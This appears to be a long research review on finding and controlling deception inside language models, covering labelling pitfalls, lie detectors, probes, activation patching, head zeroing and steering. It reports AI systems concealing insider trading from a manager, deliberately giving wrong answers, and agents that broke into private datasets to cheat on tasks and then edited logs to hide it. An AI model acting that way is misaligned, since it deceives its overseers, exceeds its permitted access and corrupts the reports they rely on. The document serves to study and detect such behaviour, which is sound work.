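Shkolnikov describes four mistakes and tests for each in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, both medium-sized models.

Deferred commitment means reading a later report as evidence of an earlier hidden choice. Shkolnikov showed the models ten numbered options and asked them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The transcript up to "DONE" is identical in every run, so the activations are too, and they cannot contain a secret choice specific to one run. When he then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When he instead wrote a secret choice into the prompt, the models gave it about 99.9% of their answer probability. Luo and colleagues had earlier interpreted changing answers in a similar game as drifting beliefs, but Shkolnikov found similar drift when no choice existed and essentially none when one did.

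Selection misattribution is the mistake of treating a randomly sampled answer as the model's preference. Shkolnikov gave the models a 20-line equipment log, asked yes-or-no counting questions about it, and recorded the scores for both answers before the software picked one. The sampling rule allowed the software to pick the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about a fifth of the sampled answers were false, including some where the model had scored the true answer higher. Labelling runs by their scores avoids this mistake for yes-or-no questions, but is harder for long answers because each sampled word changes the scores for the next.

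Utility misattribution treats any preference for a falsehood as a wish to mislead, when the model may simply have miscounted. To separate the two, Shkolnikov rebuilt an insider-trading simulation that Scheurer and colleagues first ran with GPT-4. A trading system called Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger and buys shares. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether non-public information reached it. He measured the preference for the deceptive answer $D$ over the truthful answer $T$ as

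$$q_D = \frac{P(D)}{P(D) + P(T)}$$

In some runs Amy already knew about the tip, so a denial could not fool her. When she didn't know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The difference depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones. A follow-up on how Amy's beliefs produced the effect was inconclusive. Still, this is decent evidence that something in both models responds to whether a lie could work. The two versions of the scenario may also be a better pair of prompts for patching than "lie" and "tell the truth", since they differ only in what Amy knows.

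Emergence misattribution is the mistake of crediting a model with a strategy that came from elsewhere. The model may still deceive people with that strategy, even though it didn't devise it. Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave Alpha a goal and a motive for concealment with one that also spelled out the tactic of describing the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the tactic raised concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When the models reasoned first, and he cut off the reasoning before it gave away the answer, the gaps were 36 and 29 points. A goal and a motive alone therefore didn't produce as much concealment as a prompt that also included the tactic. He did not preregister this experiment, and it doesn't show that models can't devise such a tactic themselves.

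In the simulation, Shkolnikov also gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns, and varied whether concealing the tip would preserve the gains or forfeit them. If the model were pursuing returns, this objective should increase concealment when it preserves the gains and reduce it when it forfeits them. Instead, concealment increased in all eight comparisons. With positively framed questions, the profit-seeking persona raised Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment preserved the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points.

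The models may have been imitating a stock character, the profit-hungry trader who keeps secrets, without working out what would serve that character's goal. But the comparison was exploratory, and in these conditions the models did poorly on check questions about which report would make Alpha lose its gains. If they didn't understand the payoff rule, we can infer little about what they were pursuing from concealment that worked against the stated goal. The effect also shrank when concealment was costly, as one would expect if the goal had some influence.

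Emergence misattribution is probably the least damaging of these mistakes for someone trying to locate deception, because the others can lead researchers to look for a mechanism that isn't there. When the prompt suggests a lie, the model still has to compute it, and that computation can be located, though it may differ from the one behind an unprompted lie. Shkolnikov holds that deception can be harmful wherever the strategy came from. He also concludes that no existing experiment shows that a deceptive objective is the model's own, since training, the prompt or the surrounding software could always have supplied it.

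### When the model is playing a part

Many test scenarios ask the model to play a character. In one from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Smith and colleagues gave this scenario to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which told him that it was and described its own rigid posture and unblinking gaze. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but it reads like fiction. When they asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

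A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. To a researcher who knows that Gemini normally gives its real name, "I am Qwen" looks like a lie. Telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity after MASK scenarios, but after the Qwen instruction, restoring it took extensive questioning and convincing evidence. When the instruction was to *pretend* to be Qwen, telling Gemini to stop role-playing worked again. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief, which would make the answer honest.

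This problem may be smaller in medium-sized models. Gemma 3 27B found the MASK scenarios much more plausible than the larger Gemini models did, so it may be less inclined to treat them as fiction. However, when a user who claimed to be building a bioweapon asked it a virology question and demanded a one-letter answer, it often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. Because it disclosed this, it was probably not trying to deceive the user. Smith and colleagues think it was trying to refuse while obeying the format.

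Shkolnikov tried to separate the character from the model directly. He told the models that Alpha was fictional and that they would receive their own score, then put that score in conflict with Alpha's gains. The models' own score changed concealment by about 6 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 points for Alpha's gains. This test was also exploratory, and it did not cleanly separate the character from the model.

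### Beliefs and intentions may not match any one feature

Even with perfect labels, deception might not have a single location in the model. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that strategic deception requires a belief about the consequences of an action and a belief about what someone else thinks, and that neither has to match a single internal variable the way refusal does. It borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's analogy of a visitor who tours every part of a campus and then asks where the university is. The university is the way those parts are organised. If deception is likewise a matter of how a model's parts are organised, looking for the component that contains it is a category mistake.

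Smith and colleagues add the extreme case of a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. Some replies might count as strategic deception by any behavioural standard, yet no pattern in how the table stores them would predict which other replies were deceptive. Nobody thinks language models work this way, and the example shows only that deceptive behaviour doesn't logically require a shared internal cause.

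The essay proposes breaking strategic deception into abilities that might be easier to find. The model would have to represent the world, itself and the user, pursue long-term goals, and reason out of sight. Nanda's worry about control remains, because honest models need these abilities too.

Inferring beliefs from behaviour is also harder for models than for animals. If we know what an animal wants and see what it does, we can often work out what it believes, and hunger or fear is usually a reasonable guess at its motive. For a language model, both the wants and the beliefs are uncertain. A chat model's only actions are its statements, so there may be no other behaviour to compare them with. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in studying agents, which use tools and can be observed doing one thing and reporting another.

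### Would catching every lie be enough?

A commenter on the essay suggested a way around the problem. If "the model believes Paris is the capital of France" does match something simple inside the network, researchers could detect when a model believes one thing and states another. That would catch all intentional lying, which on this view includes all strategic deception. The commenter's detector wouldn't need to identify motives, because nobody wants models to lie for any reason.

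One of the essay's writers replied that this might work for Paris but doubted it would work for beliefs such as "this safeguard is adequate" or "this program has no security flaws". It was also unclear whether researchers would have to find the representation of every relevant fact in advance. Not all deception is lying, either. A bullshitter says what they predict the listener wants to hear, without knowing or caring whether it is true, and so never contradicts a belief of their own.

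I think a lie detector would miss deception that uses only true statements, but that doesn't rule out using one. Smith and colleagues later conceded that it could catch much strategic deception if the overseer asks follow-up questions. A model that has misled someone with a carefully chosen truth must then either admit it or lie. It is still hard to label which answers are lies, though. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger might know that its answer is false, or it might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It's also unclear whether a line of fiction should count as false.

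Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, build a dataset on this narrower target. They count a model as believing a statement if any of three conditions holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool the model has just used.
- The model asserts it when asked neutrally, and contradicts it only under some pressure or incentive.
- The model could not have done well in training without taking it to be true.

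The first condition makes labelling much easier because the transcript alone is enough to tell whether a statement is a lie. Most of their 163,016 examples come from existing conversations to which they added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

The other two conditions leave more room for doubt. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept quiz questions that a model answered identically ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to another answer. They label a switch to the hinted answer as deceptive, but a model might sincerely defer to what looks like an answer key, much as Gemini seems to have accepted that it was Qwen. As for training, two models can give the same denial of a hidden goal even if only one is lying. Whether the denial is a lie depends on whether training instilled the belief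 as well as the behaviour, and researchers need to check this before they test a lie detector on such a model.

### Misbehaviour that nobody has confirmed

Usable examples are scarcest for scheming. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, define the term broadly as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They searched more than 183,420 transcripts posted on X and counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. But the count covers "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes disobedience without concealment. The transcripts also record only what a model wrote and did, so they don't establish what it believed or why it acted.

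The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a stronger candidate for deception. According to Santos Paulo (2026), in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's private datasets to cheat on their tasks, then tried to edit their activity logs to make it look as if they had followed the rules. Error is a poor explanation, since altering a log achieves little except to mislead its readers. Shkolnikov regards the incident as strong evidence of capability and risk but not of deceptive agency, because the prompt supplied the objective and the surrounding software kept the agents going. But an agent can hide its actions while pursuing a goal someone else gave it.

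Even if the log editing counts as strategic deception, outside researchers can't access the models, and one incident doesn't give them the labelled dataset they need. The incident also doesn't confirm scheming in the narrower sense, where a model behaves well only while it is being observed. No confirmed natural example of such scheming is available for training or testing a detector.

Researchers can still train a detector on other kinds of lies and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues say that nobody can currently check whether it does, though they don't claim that it will fail. If such a detector flags nothing in a new model, the model may be honest, or it may be scheming in a way the detector misses. Labels taken from a model's written reasoning don't solve this, because they identify only the cases where the model spells out its intent. A detector that passes a test based on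 these labels may therefore recognise only deception that the model has put into words.

Smith and colleagues suggest one test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled models play a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, and one of them gets the lie detector. Without it, each should win about half the time, so a higher win rate for the equipped player would show that the detector provides information. The game needs careful design, because in Werewolf, for example, a detector could succeed just by recognising who has the werewolf role. Even then, a sceptic could argue that the lying is role-play, since the rules encourage it.

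## Where do instructed lies arise, and can intervening there restore honest answers?

Studying instructed lies avoids most of the labelling problems because the experimenter knows the right answer, can check that the model is able to give it, and can ask the same question again while instructing the model to answer honestly.

### Getting a model to lie on request

Campbell and colleagues used true-or-false statements on six topics, and kept only those that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model judged correctly with more than 85% probability. They could then expect the 70-billion-parameter model to know them too. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy, but to score 5% a model has to work out the truth and answer the opposite, so they counted accuracy far below 50% as dishonest. Their best honest prompts gave over 95% accuracy and their best lying prompts under 5%.

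When told to lie, the model tended to put filler words before "True" but not before "False", which skewed any measurement of its first word. Writing the start of the answer for the model, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", solved this. One prompt didn't mention lying and only told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. It never worked well, and the model still gave the correct answer to 81% to 91% of the scientific facts.

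Model size also affects whether a model lies when instructed to. *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence*, a series of posts on what happens inside lying models, found that a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters never lied in response to its prompt, while larger models did. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 often opened its answers with "\*wink wink\*". The 70-billion-parameter version agreed that Death Valley is the highest point in the United States, then said it was being sarcastic and corrected itself. Llama 3 70B claimed that the Earth is 372 years old and that time-travelling aliens built it to store disco records, which nobody would believe. Many of these "lies" are closer to role-play than to strategic deception, and the experiments locate where a model produces a known falsehood on request.

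### The truth comes first, then the reversal

Campbell and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones under the honest prompt, then applied them to the lying runs. In the early and middle layers, many probes still worked, with accuracy of up to about 90%. After about layer 23 of 80, accuracy for many of them fell as low as 10%. Random guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so a probe at 10% is still separating true statements from false ones but labeling them the wrong way round.

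*Interpretability of LLM Deception* (2024) found a similar pattern in 20 chat models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families. It describes three stages, which *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence* traces through the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B:

1. Around layers 8 and 9, activations separate according to whether the prompt asked for honesty or lies.
2. Around layers 13 and 14, they separate according to whether the statement is true. This happens under both prompts.
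3. From about layer 13 to layer 19, the direction that separates true from false statements turns around in the lying runs.

To measure the turn, the posts compare the directions under the two prompts:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{v_{\text{honest}} \cdot v_{\text{lying}}}{\lVert v_{\text{honest}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{lying}}\rVert}, \qquad v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{true}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{false}})$$

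The result is 1 when the directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In the Qwen model that never lied, the directions stayed nearly parallel through the last layer. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which lied most of the time, they turned only part of the way.

A reversal near the end of the network is expected, because the last layers prepare the output. If the model outputs "False" for true statements, its final activations for true and false statements should differ in the opposite direction from those of an honest run. An earlier reversal is more informative. In Llama 2 70B it comes around layers 19 to 23, while attention layers before layer 40 add almost nothing directly to the scores of the two answers. So the answer seems to change well before the model begins writing it.

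The turn appears to be a general way of converting one answer into another that the prompt requires, so finding it in a model does not prove deceit. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in a task that involves no falsehood. Alice and Bob face each other across a table, with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say which side the plant is on from Bob's point of view. The direction that separates left from right turned around between the layers. On a scale from 0 (no turn) to 2 (full reversal), the average in Llama 3.1 8B was 1.40 for Bob's view and 1.45 for lying. Questions that the model simply got wrong scored 0.88, so the baseline is fairly high.

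*Can LLMs Lie?* followed a single lie through the same model, token by token. The model was asked to lie about the capital of Australia. At the question mark, its leading prediction in the late layers was "Canberra". In the formatting tokens before the reply, the candidates were "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth". At the last token before the answer, the prediction settled on "Melbourne".

These are only logit-lens readings, and similar rehearsals appear when the model tells the truth. *Can LLMs Lie?* therefore tested the sequence by blocking parts of it and averaging the results over 200 examples. Information about the subject of the question reaches the formatting tokens around layer 10, and information from words such as "lie" reaches them around layers 11 and 12. The combined result moves to the last token around layer 13. Zeroing MLP layers at the formatting tokens, anywhere from layer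 1 to 15, greatly reduced lying and often restored the truthful answer, but it had much less effect when the prompt asked for the truth.

The exact place varies between models, even within a family, so layer numbers from one model are a poor guide to another. The same study found the relevant layers somewhat later in Qwen 2.5 7B than in Llama 3.1 8B. The reversal comes about a quarter of the way through Llama 2 70B, but about halfway through Llama 2 7B.

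### What an honest run can repair

Campbell and colleagues replaced the attention outputs in layers 19 to 23 of a lying run with those from an honest run on the same statement. Accuracy rose from 2% to 63%. With accuracy in place of the logit difference, and 96% as the honest score, recovery is

$$\frac{63 - 2}{96 - 2} \approx 0.65$$

Patching only the 46 heads that their search had picked out, 0.9% of all heads in the model, worked better than patching all 320 heads in those layers. Accuracy on scientific facts reached 83%. They suspect that some of the other heads work against honesty, or that patching too many heads adds noise. This figure is slightly flattering, since the test set included the 50 statements they had used to choose the heads. The other five topics are a fairer test:

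| Topic | Honest prompt | Lying prompt | Lying prompt, 46 heads patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 0.86 |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 0.81 |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 0.72 |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% | 0.69 |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 0.62 |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 0.33 |

On inventions, the patched model was right 40.2% of the time, which is still worse than guessing, compared with 81.1% under the honest prompt. An overseer who relied on this patch would get mostly correct answers about cities but mostly wrong ones about inventions.

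The effect of patching depends on wording as well as topic. With a different lying prompt and a different opening for the answer, patching the same heads raised accuracy on inventions from 7.9% to 89.0%, close to the honest score of 93.7%. When the prompt asked for answers "in a lying manner", patching raised accuracy on scientific facts to 88.1%. With "in an inaccurate manner", it reached only 44.0%, although the unpatched model was equally wrong under both prompts. Campbell and colleagues had found the heads using a prompt that called the model "lying, and deceitful". The heads may be partly specific to deceit, with requests for inaccuracy using other heads, or they may respond to particular words.

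The researchers also patched in the opposite direction, putting heads from a lying run into an honest one. With the original prompts, this lowered accuracy on scientific facts from 96.2% to 19.5%. But under a prompt that asked for "deceptive" answers, it lowered accuracy on the companies questions only from 98.4% to 95.3%, even though putting honest heads into the lying run raised accuracy from 2.3% to 97.7%. In that case, patching the 46 heads was enough to restore honest answers, but something else in the network could keep answers honest even when those heads came from a lying run.

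### Does patching import the answer?

Patching uses an honest run on the same question, which an overseer who suspects a model of lying does not have. If she had one, she could read the answer from it. In the main experiment, the experimenters obtained the honest run by changing the prompt. That run was correct on 96.2% of the scientific facts, compared with 83.0% for the patched run.

The need for an honest run would matter less if the patch switched off a lying mechanism, because researchers might then find another way to switch it off. But the patched heads might instead carry the judgement "this statement is false" from the honest run, where nothing had reversed it. The later layers of the lying run would then receive the correct answer from the honest run, and the mechanism that reverses answers could still be intact.

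Patching between runs on two different statements would help show whether the patch turns off lying or carries over a judgement about the statement. Suppose the model is instructed to lie about the false claim that the turtle is the fastest mammal, and the honest activations come from a run on the true claim that the Earth is 4.54 billion years old. If the patch turns off lying, the model should say "false", which is correct for the turtle. If the patch carries over a judgement, the model should say "true", which was correct for the Earth. Campbell and colleagues used the same statement in both runs, so the two explanations predict the same result in their experiments. They acknowledge that the reversal they found could reflect a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit, or something about the answer tokens.

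Patching the 46 heads at the last token alone raised accuracy only from 4.4% to 8.8%. Patching the last 5 tokens gave 35.2%, the last 15 gave 70.4%, and the last 25 gave the full 83.0%. So the patch doesn't work by inserting a finished answer at the last token, but it could still work by supplying a judgement about the statement that the model stores across several earlier tokens.

Yang and colleagues come closer to the needed test. They replaced the outputs of attention heads in honest runs with *average* outputs from lying runs. An average over many statements, some true and some false, does not indicate whether any one of them is true. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few heads still produced most of the effect on the answer, and the heads with the largest effects were in layers 13 to 15. *Can LLMs Lie?* had identified much the same layers in that model by a different method.

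This is reasonable evidence that a few heads carry something like an instruction to lie, separate from the answer itself. It isn't conclusive, because replacing a head's output with an average also removes whatever that head contributed to the correct answer, and this loss would also change the gap between the two answers' scores, which is what they measured. The patch also turned the direction separating true from false statements as it turns in lying runs, which is harder to explain as mere loss of information. They caution that the turn may not cause the lie, since both could have a common cause. Their experiment also made an honest model behave more like a lying one, whereas an overseer would want to make a lying model behave more like an honest one.

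### Stopping lies without an honest run

The zeroing experiment in *Can LLMs Lie?* avoids the objection, because setting a head's output to zero adds no information about any question. It used questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly more than 90% of the time when asked normally and wrongly more than 90% of the time when told to lie. The search first found the single head whose removal reduced lying most, then the best second head to remove along with it, and so on. Finding 12 of the 1,024 heads this way means testing about 12,000 combinations, whereas testing every possible set of 12 would be infeasible.

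Setting those 12 heads to zero reduced the rate of lying to the rate of ordinary error. The rate was measured as one minus the probability of the correct token, so reducing the model to gibberish would not have produced this drop. Finding the heads required questions with known answers, but only once, in advance. An overseer could then leave the heads switched off for questions whose answers she doesn't know. This result is therefore much better evidence than the patching result that locating deception helps control it.

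There is less evidence that the effect extends beyond one-word answers. In the study's example, when told to invent an answer to "Who is Jeff Bezos?", the model described a line cook from New Orleans who specialised in jambalaya. With 20 heads zeroed, it described the founder of Amazon. This is encouraging, but one example isn't enough to establish how often the method works.

Steering also needs no honest run at the time of use, because it uses the same vector for every question. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, steering layers 10 to 15 of the same model towards honesty raised the share of honest answers under a lying prompt from 20% to 60%. This is a useful degree of control, but 40% of the answers were still dishonest. Steering the other way reduced the share of honest answers to zero.

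The study measured the cost of steering on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Steering | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Towards lying, half strength | 57.1% |
| None | 61.3% |
| Towards honesty, half strength | 59.4% |
| Towards honesty, full strength | 59.7% |

Full-strength honesty steering lowered the score by 1.6 percentage points. Since steering in either direction lowered it, part of the loss may come simply from disturbing the activations. The study suggests instead that lying may share neurons with creative or hypothetical thinking. It also found that steering made a simulated sales agent more honest but generally worse at selling. These results come from steering, so we can't infer from them how zeroing the 12 heads would affect the model's other abilities.

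*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that steering also affects a larger model, raising the honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B on the MASK benchmark from 53.6% to 81.2%. Some MASK scenarios read like fiction, so part of this gain may come from making the model stop playing a role.

*Interpretability of LLM Deception* most directly supports the idea that location matters. In all the models tested, the few layers and heads that patching identified as responsible for lying were in the third stage, where the true-or-false direction turns. Steering effectively reduced lying only when applied to layers in that stage. If this holds, a researcher unaware of the stages could apply a good honesty direction at the wrong depth and conclude that steering doesn't work.

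For instructed lies, though, deleting the instruction is much simpler than any of these methods and would do as well as zeroing 12 heads. Zeroing brought the model down to its rate of ordinary error, which the study defines as how often the model is wrong when nobody tells it to lie. Zeroing is therefore useful mainly where the overseer can't control the prompt, for instance when a company lets customers write their own instructions for its model.

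### Switching off deceit or switching off obedience

Even a successful intervention may not act on deception. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover objects that a direction built by contrasting honest and lying instructions may encode compliance with the word "lie". The 12 heads could have the same problem. If they carry the word "lie" from the prompt to where the model forms its answer, zeroing them stops instructed lies by making the model ignore the request. It would not stop lies the model tells without being instructed to.

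An observation by Yang and colleagues supports this worry. They computed a direction by comparing runs in which the model followed instructions to be honest with runs in which it followed instructions to lie. Along this direction, failed lies, where the model was told to lie but told the truth anyway, looked like successful lies. The direction therefore tracked the instruction rather than the answer. A separate direction, computed by comparing successful with failed lies, grouped the failed lies with the honest answers. Researchers who want to detect lying, rather than instructions to lie, probably need the second kind of comparison.

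Llama 2 70B lied readily when told to be deceitful but mostly ignored a plain instruction to swap "True" and "False". If lying were just following an instruction to reverse the answer, the swap prompt should have worked at least as well. But that prompt also told the model that it was being evaluated and should be competent, which may have encouraged correct answers.

Researchers could zero the 12 heads and give the model a harmless task that also requires changing its first answer, such as describing the table from Bob's side. If the model fails, the heads serve a general ability to transform answers, and removing them does more damage than MMLU would reveal, because most MMLU questions require only the plain answer. If it succeeds, the heads are more specific to lying, or at least to instructions that mention it.

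### How concentrated is instructed lying?

The small numbers of heads, 46 of 5,120 in one model and 12 of 1,024 in another, suggest a compact mechanism, but other results suggest that much more of the network is involved.

The most relevant results come from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), which compared lying with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In each of 12 models, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output changed between true and false statements, and again by how much it changed between users with right and wrong beliefs. The two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. In the seven models tested for instructed lying, the overlap between the top heads for lying and those for sycophancy ranged from 25% to 74%.

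He then patched the heads shared by sycophancy and judgements of factual truth from a clean run to test whether they were sufficient, and replaced them with their average output to test whether they were necessary. The same interventions on random heads had little effect in most of these tests.

| Model | Gap restored by patching | Effect of averaging the heads out |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19.4% | 12.9% |
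| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.1% | −5.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.2% | −20.1% |

A positive figure in the last column means that the model depended on the heads, as Mistral did. In the two larger models, removing the heads did not produce the expected loss, and Pandey concludes that other components can perform the same function. If so, ablation would be less useful for controlling models at the upper end of the medium range. However, the comparison covers only one smaller model and two versions of one larger model, and it concerns sycophancy more directly than instructed lying. Patching also closed less than a fifth of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs in every model, so most of the gap came from elsewhere.

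MLP layers are one candidate source of instructed lies. Pandey removed 16 of them one at a time from Qwen 2.5 72B, and 14 of these removals changed the output of the shared heads. Removing some of the later layers had a large effect on the answer but barely affected the heads, so those layers must influence the answer by another route. A search confined to attention heads would miss these contributions.

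Azmain's student poster, *Attribution Graph Analysis of Instructed Deception in Large Language Models*, argues that instructed lies have an even more distributed origin, though on thinner evidence. He asked Qwen3-4B questions about invented facts, using prompts that differed only in the word "correctly" or "incorrectly". He traced which internal features influenced the answer and found ten, in layers 8 to 14, that appeared in all seven of his deceptive cases and none of the honest ones. Removing any one of them did not restore the truthful answer, but reversing all ten and doubling their strength did. He concludes that processes favouring the truth compete with processes suppressing it, rather than the model first evaluating the statement and then inverting the result.

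Seven cases in a model below the medium range can't outweigh the 20 models in which the three stages appeared, and reversing ten features at double strength is a strong intervention. But three of his ten features seemed to represent correctness, and suppressing them made the lie stronger. Similarly, when Pandey silenced the shared heads in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual questions barely changed. Components that are especially active during a falsehood may be detecting that it is false. If so, an overseer who removed them because they are active during lies would remove the model's resistance to lying.

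The compact and distributed results may be compatible. In the sequence that *Can LLMs Lie?* traced, many MLP layers help prepare the lie, but the instruction has to travel from the word "lie" to the formatting tokens, and the result has to travel on to the last token. Attention heads carry all of this information between tokens, so a few of them can form a bottleneck for a computation spread over much of the network. Zeroing those heads would then stop the lie without removing the model's ability to construct it. This would work only if the lie depends on that route, which is likely when the reason for lying is a word in the prompt and less certain when the model has inferred the reason itself.

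## Does the same hold when nobody told the model to deceive?

If a model works out for itself that lying would help it, its prompt contains no word like "lie" for attention heads to carry forward, but some of the mechanism may still be the same. Yang and colleagues gave their models role-plays without telling them to lie, such as one about a salesman who gains by overstating a product's quality. The direction that separates true from false statements still reversed between layers. But the direction that separates left from right also reverses when a model describes a table from the other side, so this is weak evidence about deception. Better evidence requires many runs in which a model deceives without being told to, with labels that don't depend on guessing what the model meant.

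### Five settings where deception pays

Merrill and Srivastava built five settings in which one side knows something the other doesn't and can gain by misleading it. A program holds the full state of the game and labels each action by a fixed rule.

| Setting | What only the model's side knows | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff, a card game | Its own hand | Playing face-down cards that don't match the rank it claims |
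| Maze guide, paid per instruction | The whole maze | Recommending a move that is not on a shortest path |
| Investment adviser, paid by commission | Returns, risks and commissions | Recommending the product with the highest commission, the lowest expected return and the highest risk |
| Used-car seller | A list of defects | Concealing the defect the buyer asks about |
| Job candidate | Any competing offer | Claiming a better offer than it has |

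They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. From each starting state, they sampled until they had one honest and one deceptive trace. Both traces therefore share a prompt, which avoids the differences in wording that complicate comparisons between instructions to be honest and instructions to lie.

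No prompt orders the model to deceive, but some come close. The car seller must choose between actions named "DISCLOSE_ISSUE" and "CONCEAL_ISSUE". The maze guide's stated goal is to earn more by keeping the explorer in the maze longer, which is close to asking for bad directions. The maze labels are also the least reliable. They count any move off the shortest path as deceptive, even if the model merely chose badly, as Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge. In all five settings, the labels compare what the model did with the true state of the game and don't record its intent.

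### Finding the sentence where a trace turns

Merrill and Srivastava count the deceptive outcomes among 50 continuations from each point, as described earlier. This resampling builds on *Thought Anchors* (2025), which looked for sentences with an outsized influence on a model's final response. Here is an invented profile for the car seller, after the buyer asks about oil spots under the engine:

| Last sentence kept | Deceptive continuations out of 50 | Rate | Change |
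|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The buyer wants to know about oil. | 11 | 0.22 | |
| 2. The engine does have a serious leak. | 10 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 3. Admitting that could cost me the sale. | 16 | 0.32 | +0.12 |
| 4. I'll say I never noticed any spots. | 41 | 0.82 | +0.50 |
| 5. That sounds natural and reassuring. | 43 | 0.86 | +0.04 |

Sentence 4 is the commitment juncture because it is the only sentence that raises the rate by more than 0.3. Although sentence 3 states the motive, about two thirds of the continuations from there are still honest. The model was more likely to admit the leak than to hide it until a random draw produced sentence 4. Shkolnikov thinks the original GPT-4 insider-trading experiment carries the same risk of mistaking a random draw for a preference.

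The profile also suggests a way to intervene without access to activations. If an overseer deletes sentence 4 and lets the model continue from sentence 3, the chance of deception falls from 82% to 32%. Merrill and Srivastava propose this kind of local revision, but the juncture is hard to spot in time. They used a search for the steepest rise so that they had to test only 14 or 15 points per trace, but processing 100,000 traces still took about 24 graphics processors six weeks.

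A classifier that recognises junctures would need far less computation. Merrill and Srivastava trained several on four settings and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that saw only the words reached an AUROC of at most 0.54, barely better than guessing. Those that combined attention patterns with activations reached between 0.70 and 0.76, depending on the model. The models' internals therefore carry some signal of the turn across quite different kinds of deception, but using classifiers this inaccurate as alarms would often interrupt honest reasoning.

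### Traces with no moment of commitment

The share of deceptive traces that contain a juncture depends heavily on the setting as well as the model. A juncture appeared in 81.8% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's deceptive maze traces, but in only 2.0% of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's deceptive job negotiations.

The honest traces suggest one reason. In GPT-OSS-20B, 16.0% of deceptive traces contain a sharp turn towards deception, while 71.0% of honest traces contain a sharp turn away from it. Suppose the prompt alone makes the model 80% likely to deceive. In a deceptive trace, that likelihood can rise by only 20 points, so a single jump of more than 30 is possible only if it falls first. In an honest trace from the same prompt, it has to fall by 80. Deception may therefore often be GPT-OSS-20B's default in these settings, and the model may need a decisive sentence to turn honest.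 The smaller Qwen model shows the reverse pattern, with turns in 58.2% of deceptive traces and 21.2% of honest ones. If GPT-OSS-20B does deceive by default, researchers looking for the origin of its deception should examine how it processes the prompt, before it writes any reasoning.

Studies of other decisions also find that models settle on a choice early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict from a model's activations whether it would use a tool, before it had produced any reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid and repeatedly interrupted its reasoning to force a choice. Among 753 decisions that the model eventually announced in its reasoning, its preferred move had settled before the announcement in 99.87% of cases, typically 523 tokens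 earlier. A sentence that announces a decision is thus poor evidence of when the model made it. Resampling is less vulnerable to this problem because it measures which decisions follow from the text so far, whether or not the text announces one.

A decision can also build up without any turning point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model quiz questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added more and more of that reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The model's likelihood of giving the wrong answer usually rose gradually, without jumping at any one sentence. If a lie forms this way, a study that examines only turning points will miss it.

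Sharp turns aren't unique to deception either. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) studied maths, science and logic problems that three medium-sized models could solve only by reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the most influential sentence typically raised the model's confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most influential one. The components involved in a deceptive juncture might therefore belong to a general process of settling on an answer.

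### Which heads support the deceptive sentence?

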